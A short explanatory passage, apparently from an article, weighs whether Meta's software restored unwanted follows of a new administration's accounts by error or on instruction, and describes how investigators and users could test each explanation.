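| Software error | The software restored follows that users had removed, probably for unrelated accounts too |
| Forced following | The software added people who had never followed the official account, on an instruction that named it |

An investigator could start with users who said they had unfollowed an account more than once, then check a random sample of other users to see how common the problem was. If users were just as likely to find themselves following an unrelated account again that week, such as a singer's, a general fault would be the best explanation. If it happened only with the new administration's accounts, the handover could still be the cause, so the investigator would need the instructions Meta's engineers gave the software and any messages explaining them.

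Users could provide a partial check if they had downloaded the list of accounts they followed both before and after the inauguration. A user who finds an account only on the second list, and is sure they never pressed the follow button for it, would have a stronger case than someone with a screenshot taken afterwards.
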